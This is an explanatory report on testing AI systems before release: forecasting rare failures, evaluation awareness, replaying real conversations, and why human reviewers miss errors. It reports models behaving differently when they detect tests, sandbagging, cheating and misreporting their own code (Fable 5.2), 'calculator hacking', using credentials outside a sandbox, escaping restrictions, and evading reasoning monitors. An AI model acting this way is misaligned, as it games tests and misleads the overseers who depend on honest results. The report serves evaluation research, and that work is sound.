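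The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Still, a factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the truth were 1 in 100. More than a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than that.

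Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If the company tests its system on summer claims, the ten highest scores may not help predict failures on claims for burst pipes in January. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and developers can go further by replaying real conversations. But Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain when the queries change.

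### Finding rare outputs with an unsafe copy

Running every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single run can miss and presents a way to measure it with less compute.

The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers first took one "greedy" answer per request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, with the usual randomness. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

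| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. It does not mean that the model usually answers harmfully. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these failures and would have ranked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe.

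With so many answers, even a low error rate in the judge could also distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate was similar for all five models, that rate was at most about 2 in 100,000, too low to explain most of Llama's 74.0%.

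Angell and colleagues avoid needing 10,000 answers by using importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. They can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write.

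Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives the same answers half the time. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled the original model 500 times instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

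In practice, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It is less reliable if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original, because the researchers may never see the original's typical failures. It also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the insurance company could not use it on a model it rents over the internet, although the developer could.

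Angell and colleagues used the method to study how rewording a request affects the answer. They had another model write 25 innocent rewordings for each of 309 of the requests. For one request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 7 million. The worst rewording raised it to about 1 in 700, even though it wasn't written to trick the model. A reviewer who has tested one wording of a claim thousands of times may therefore know little about how the system will handle the next customer's wording.

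They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests is likely to be harder.

### Right once and right every time

The same gap appears in ordinary tasks unrelated to harmful requests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related variants.

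The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score, explained in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), required a model to get all four variants in a family right across repeated attempts. On that score, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Given several attempts, the same models could solve every family, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

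A clean batch doesn't guarantee that the system will get similar cases right. A reviewer who sees it handle a complicated flood claim correctly may conclude that it can handle flood claims. She is probably right, but it might still get the next, almost identical claim wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam therefore deliberately concentrates on weak spots, and the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are at work. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73% of wrong answers. If the insurance company's 300 test claims contained only typed text, and customers later attach photographs of dented cars, the clean batch would not have tested the part of the job where models are most likely to make mistakes.

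### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that drafts fail independently. If the system tends to get all claims of one type right or all of them wrong, 300 drafts provide much less evidence than 300 independent drafts would. In the extreme case, a batch with 10 drafts for each of 30 types of claim provides only as much evidence as 30 independent drafts, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to about 10%.

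The exam results suggest that failures cluster. To pass a family, a model must give at least eight correct answers, because each family has four variants and the model attempts each more than once. If errors were scattered at random, a model that gets 98% of answers right would pass at most 85% of families, and one that gets 96% right would pass at most 72%. The five best models averaged 85.8%, slightly above even the higher figure, so their errors must fall more heavily on some families than on others. A tester therefore learns more from 300 drafts spread over many types of claim than from 300 drafts of a few common types.

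Bunching also makes the average number of failures a poor guide to how bad a single day in deployment can be. If one of 100 human claims handlers working independently misreads a policy, only that person's cases are affected, but copies of one AI system all share the same misreading. Suppose the system still averages 10 failures a day. If the failures are independent, a day with more than 20 will come less than once a year. But the same average could also come from 364 days without a failure and one day with 3,650, perhaps when a storm brings in thousands of claims that depend on a clause the system misreads. A test on a randomly chosen day would then almost always be clean.

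Such a cluster can be easier to notice than failures scattered over a year, and the company might fix them all with one change. But by then, letters may already have gone out to thousands of customers. Buying a second system from another company may not help much. Kelly and colleagues found that models from several companies failed some of the same questions, so two systems that agree can both be wrong.

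This arithmetic is least reliable when people choose their inputs to exploit the system. If a company lets customers resubmit claims, an inflated claim with a 1% chance of approval on each attempt has a 63% chance of being approved at least once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries in this way, and that their forecasts do not cover this. If 500 people a day copied a wording that works reliably, the failure rate would be at least 0.5%, fifty times the rate of 1 in 10,000. A random sample of earlier claims would not have contained that wording, because nobody had discovered it yet.

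## Do AI systems behave in use as they did in tests?

Even a very large batch of test cases predicts little if the AI system behaves differently once people start using it. Its behaviour can change because the inputs change, as when an insurer tests a system on typed claims and customers then send photographs. It can also change because the model detects that it is, or may be, in a test (evaluation awareness) and acts differently. The insurer can add photographs to its tests, but extra cases won't help much if the model can detect that all of them are tests.

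The two causes are hard to separate because a model responds only to its input, so any clue that it is being tested must be there. Souly and colleagues, in their study of whether models would sabotage safety research, distinguish clues in the task from clues in the environment. A request to make another AI model less inclined to protect itself is a clue in the task, since few users ask for that. A program that returns an obviously made-up result is a clue in the environment. If real users bring the same tasks as the testers, clues in the task will affect the model's behaviour in the same way, and the test is still a fair guide. Clues from an unrealistic test environment are absent in real use, so they can make the test's result misleading.

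A model's behavior can change a lot in ordinary use, even without evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in 20 ways. The rates often changed more while one model was in use than when OpenAI moved to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the model's standing instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. A rate measured in October may therefore be wrong by December even if nobody has retrained the model.

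### What a model might do differently in a test

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie release decisions to risk thresholds that rely partly on test results. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, those results can therefore distort the decision to release it.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, as people often assume, but *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes other possibilities. The model might behave worse because it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. It might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of how tests work to cheat. Testers who know only that a model is aware of the test can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

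### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can scan it for remarks about being in a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned in writing and in 26.5% when it did not. The figures for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%.

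These counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that do not reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, yet did not clearly act unaware of them. Training can also change what a model writes down. OpenAI studies a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible as training continues.

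According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. In thezvi's view, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, even when it didn't mention them.

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

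The score depends on which questions the researchers ask and on the style of the transcript. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's ability by up to 0.08, compared with questions chosen to suit that model. When six models judged one another's transcripts of real work, every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not consider that possibility during a task.

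A third method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany awareness of a test. This can work even when the model writes nothing about the test. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened or suppressed such patterns and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. That is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a remark in the model's reasoning, which might not affect what the model does.

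Anthropic used internal readouts to audit Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator reviewed each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

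As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed those choices, or in which direction. The 43% is a good reason to trust the audit less, but someone deciding whether to use Mythos 5.2 still can't tell whether it is safer or more dangerous than it looked in the audit.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Building a test from real conversations reduces the clues that tell a model it is being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this with a method called deployment simulation. They take conversations that people had with an older model, with identifying information removed, and choose user messages at random. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast of how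 often the new model will misbehave in use. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. However, these forecasts used a method that they had changed after GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, so the researchers could already have known how those models behaved.

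OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate was 30 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 20 or 45 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. They compared it with a traditional test made of prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. That test covers only banned content, such as sexual material or help with violence. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the traditional test 54%, little better than chance.

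These percentages are less useful before a release, when nobody knows which rates will change by that much, so a manager who sees a forecast increase cannot assume that it has an 84% chance of being right. The simulation was also no more accurate on average than simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was closer than that guess for 11 of the 20 categories overall, and for 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a company most needs a warning.

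The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the inputs and the model were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from how they ran the replay. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Flaws in the simulation therefore caused more forecasting error than changes in what people asked between one model and the next.

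### Can models tell a replay from real use?

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare traditional tests with real use on three signs of evaluation awareness.

| Sign of awareness | Real ChatGPT use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
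| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The traditional tests were easy to spot because of features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution".

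Replaying an AI agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and websites that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, where 50% would mean that the third model could not tell the sessions apart.

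OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that a replay is artificial, and that more capable models are better at detecting them. A replay that seems real to one model may therefore not seem real to the next. Replaying an ordinary chat doesn't require simulated tools, but chats leave out much of what agents do.

### What the replays leave out

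OpenAI does not expect Williams and colleagues' method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that answers 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. Extrapolating from small samples, as Jones and colleagues do, might help measure rarer failures, but the method does not yet include anything like this.

The ChatGPT results also cover only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The method replays one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. It also uses old conversations, which won't include the new requests people make once a model can do something new.

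Another obstacle for outside evaluators is that they rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

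That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, and it gives a regulator or university a way to check a developer's claims. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations could not have contained it. However, the errors were much larger for failures in agents' work, such as lying about tool use or misreporting which work was complete. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work where such failures occur.

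Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was much larger when a model concealed its uncertainty, because the final answer may show no sign of it.

### When models do worse in the test

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised coding sessions. OpenAI had expected that models might behave better when they knew they were in a test, but found that they respected warnings more often in real use.

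Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. With a gap in that range, a model that respected half of the warnings in the test would respect between 60% and 87% in use. The range is too wide for a developer to correct a test score by adding a standard amount.

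The models' reasoning suggests an explanation. They stated that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, but their success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's instruction may ignore it, thinking that this is how to pass the test.

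These percentages do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have been clearer than others, and so easier both to recognise and to respect. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The test was still useful for comparing models.

The models sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases where they were doing someone's real work, they wrote that they were in a test. If a model takes less care with work it treats as having no real consequences, this mistake could harm the person whose files it is changing.

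### When models do better in the test

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a contrasting result. The experiment gave models a task with an easy opportunity to cheat. Two versions of the task were identical, except that one began with a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

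Because only one sentence changed, this comparison isolates the effect of telling the model about a test better than Hsu and Arnesen's approximate matching can. But it does not measure how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use, because both versions were artificial tasks. The findings come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. To save money, peralice tested only one added sentence on one task, choosing the most telling of the prompt changes from an earlier post. That sentence is also a far more obvious clue than most tests would contain.

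Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, the runs that the grader marked as cheating looked like false alarms, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that Fable had misreported some numbers in its own code, in ways that mattered to the solution. A reviewer who relied on the model's account would have cleared those runs.

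Training may help explain why one model behaves better in a test and another behaves worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of these tasks were faulty or impossible, so they mainly taught the model to cheat. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. It had apparently learned that different rules apply when it is being graded. A test could therefore make Hacker Opus look much more dangerous than it would be in an ordinary conversation, while making Fable 5.2 look more honest.

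### What awareness does to the evidence for safety

Developers often measure progress by comparing a new model's test results with its predecessor's. That comparison can mislead if the new model is also better at recognising tests. In 2025, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before and after training meant to stop them from acting covertly. The models misbehaved less afterwards, but they also reasoned more often about being in a test. The rate of such reasoning rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Apollo concluded that this awareness could explain part of the improvement.

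The same doubt applies to more recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also expressed more suspicion of being in a test than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, so if peralice's result holds more widely, part of this improvement may not carry over to real use.

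In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company says this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment. A model might also deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, so a poor score on a test of dangerous abilities does not necessarily show that the model lacks them.

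The report also extends the concern to monitoring after release. If models understand how people monitor them better than researchers think, Anthropic can be less confident that they won't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Monitoring real work avoids relying on an unrealistic test, but a model might still behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

### How far more realistic tests can help

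Anthropic is trying to make its tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. There is good evidence that this can work for ordinary tasks. Souly and colleagues built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, based on how the real one behaved. They gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

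But the models could still identify the sabotage scenarios as tests in the improved simulation. The tasks themselves probably revealed this, and better files or more natural users cannot fix that. Some of the most serious risks arise only in situations that a model rarely meets in real work, so a model might treat them as likely tests, however well testers build them. Realistic tests are therefore less dependable for rare, serious failures than for common ones.

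Realism can still make a test more useful when the test targets a failure that has already happened. After a model built for very long tasks broke out of its restrictions, OpenAI wrote tests based on the incidents and tried to match the length and variety of real tasks. It found that improvements on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. However, developers have no real incidents to copy when testing for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

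For this reason, Anthropic also plans to rely on evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. Another approach is to reduce the effect of test awareness on behaviour. In its constitution for Claude, a document setting out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Developers can check this by giving a model the same tasks with strong, weak and no clues that they are tests, and publishing the failure rate for each. Whether the model recognised the test matters much less if the three rates are close. If they are as far apart as Fable 5.2's 34% and 7%, people deciding whether to release the model should not rely on the lower figure.

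## Why do people miss errors when a system is usually right?

People may check an AI system differently in deployment than in tests, even if the system itself behaves the same way. Reviewers in a test know they are looking for failures, and they usually find some. In deployment they may go for days without seeing one, which makes the next failure easier to miss. Psychologists have found several reasons for this, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a break may help a reviewer whose attention is fading, but it won't help one who trusts the system too much.

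### The jobs that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both of these tasks.

An operator who adjusts a chemical process by hand every day learns to do it in a few smooth steps. After months of only watching an automated system do it, she may overcorrect, making the output swing above and below its target. She can't easily tell whether the original fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. She also takes over only after something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than usual.

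The operator may also know too little about what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that.

A company often installs a machine because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. If the company then asks the operator to check those decisions as they happen, it gives her what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", since she can judge only whether they look acceptable.

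Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on earlier studies, and it mostly concerns machines that follow fixed rules. It applies best to people who must step in quickly, and less well to someone checking an insurance company's draft decisions, who can stop and reread one. But one of its points applies to both: the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice at handling failures.

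### Attention fades during a long watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Now and then it made a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That conclusion is stronger than these numbers justify, since people who catch nearly three-quarters of the signals are still useful. But a company that tested its reviewers for 20 minutes would overestimate how well they do over a whole shift.

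Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, which *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines as a probability of critical errors that rises with time on the task. Giving a bored operator something to do doesn't necessarily help. Bainbridge observed that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

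An alert reviewer can still miss failures because she expects so few of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. After some practice, the students saw 160 images, half of them cancerous, and then 960 more. Of those 960, 10% were cancerous for one group and 90% for the other. The researchers told the students the percentage before each block of images.

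When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When 90% were cancerous, students called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. Tiredness alone cannot explain this, because both groups sorted the same number of images.

Some of this is sensible. A person who knows that only one cell in ten is cancerous should want stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous. But she should also consider that missing a cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

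Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote may not help. If seven people judge independently and each has a 48.9% chance of catching a cancerous cell, a majority will catch it only 47.6% of the time. Epping and colleagues also found that, in the students' actual answers, groups of seven missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. A company could instead investigate whenever even one reviewer objects, but it would then have more false alarms.

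Showing people more positive cases during practice can reduce misses. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes images that need labels with images whose answers it already knows, and it gives feedback on the known ones. Raising the cancerous share of the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, even though the share among the images that needed labels stayed at 20%.

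The students' results also suggest that reviewers may catch a smaller share of failures in deployment, where failures are usually rarer than in tests.

### Automation bias

An AI system usually suggests an answer, and people may accept it too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

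| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. The groups also rejected about a fifth of the system's correct suggestions, so none of them simply copied it.

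*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the AI system was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images without a suggestion, and some of those images may have been harder than the others.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. Experience therefore seems to protect people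 more in some tasks than in others, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

People can also treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. If the insurance company's system highlights suspicious clauses, a reviewer may read the other clauses less carefully than she would without the highlighting.

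Warning people about the danger may not be enough. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may be partly how people take advice in general.

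AI assistance does not always mislead people when the AI is wrong, and the form of the assistance seems to matter. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

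### Anchoring on what comes first

Anchoring means that a number or answer a person sees first pulls her own estimate towards it. Automation bias depends on trusting a machine, but anchoring can occur even when the person has no reason to trust the first number. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

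An AI suggestion is much more informative than a wheel of fortune, so people should usually give it some weight, but they may give it too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people read the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. The book attributes this to anchoring. But comparing people who saw a score with people who didn't cannot distinguish anchoring from trust in the algorithm. Testing for anchoring would require showing everyone the same score, some before they formed a view and others afterwards.

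The usual remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. This takes longer because reviewers have to work through each case themselves. It may also leave some automation bias in place, since they can still abandon a correct judgment when they see that the system's answer is different. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Their reasons for changing the rating were more mixed, and sometimes the AI output showed them something they had overlooked.

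### Losing track of what the system is doing

People learn about a task by doing it, but if an AI agent does it for them, they may see only a finished result that looks plausible. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who used an agent to complete programming tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch.

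Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they remained very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases right after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 one task later. The samples are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment also had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it can't show how much of the problem came from delegating the work.

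Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, and their accounts suggest how people lose track of what an agent is doing. One watched YouTube while an agent worked. Another asked for a new feature, tried a few functions and moved on without reading the code. People could also exchange many messages with an agent while typing little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". A company that counts messages or clicks would wrongly conclude that these users were supervising closely. Many agents also ask for permission before they act, and a user who approves these requests may not be checking them closely either.

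### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes can act at once. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could see the system's suggestion while they made their ratings, so anchoring may explain some of what looks like automation bias. A company can investigate why its reviewers miss failures by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
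|---|---|
| Fading attention | The same reviewers early and late in a shift |
| Rare targets | The same failures mixed with many others, and with few |
| Automation bias | The same cases with a wrong suggestion, and with none |
| Anchoring | The same suggestion before and after reviewers record their own view |
| Lost awareness | Reviewers who followed the work, and reviewers who saw only the result |

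### What happens after months of use

Most experiments last a few hours, so they can't show whether people change as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use.

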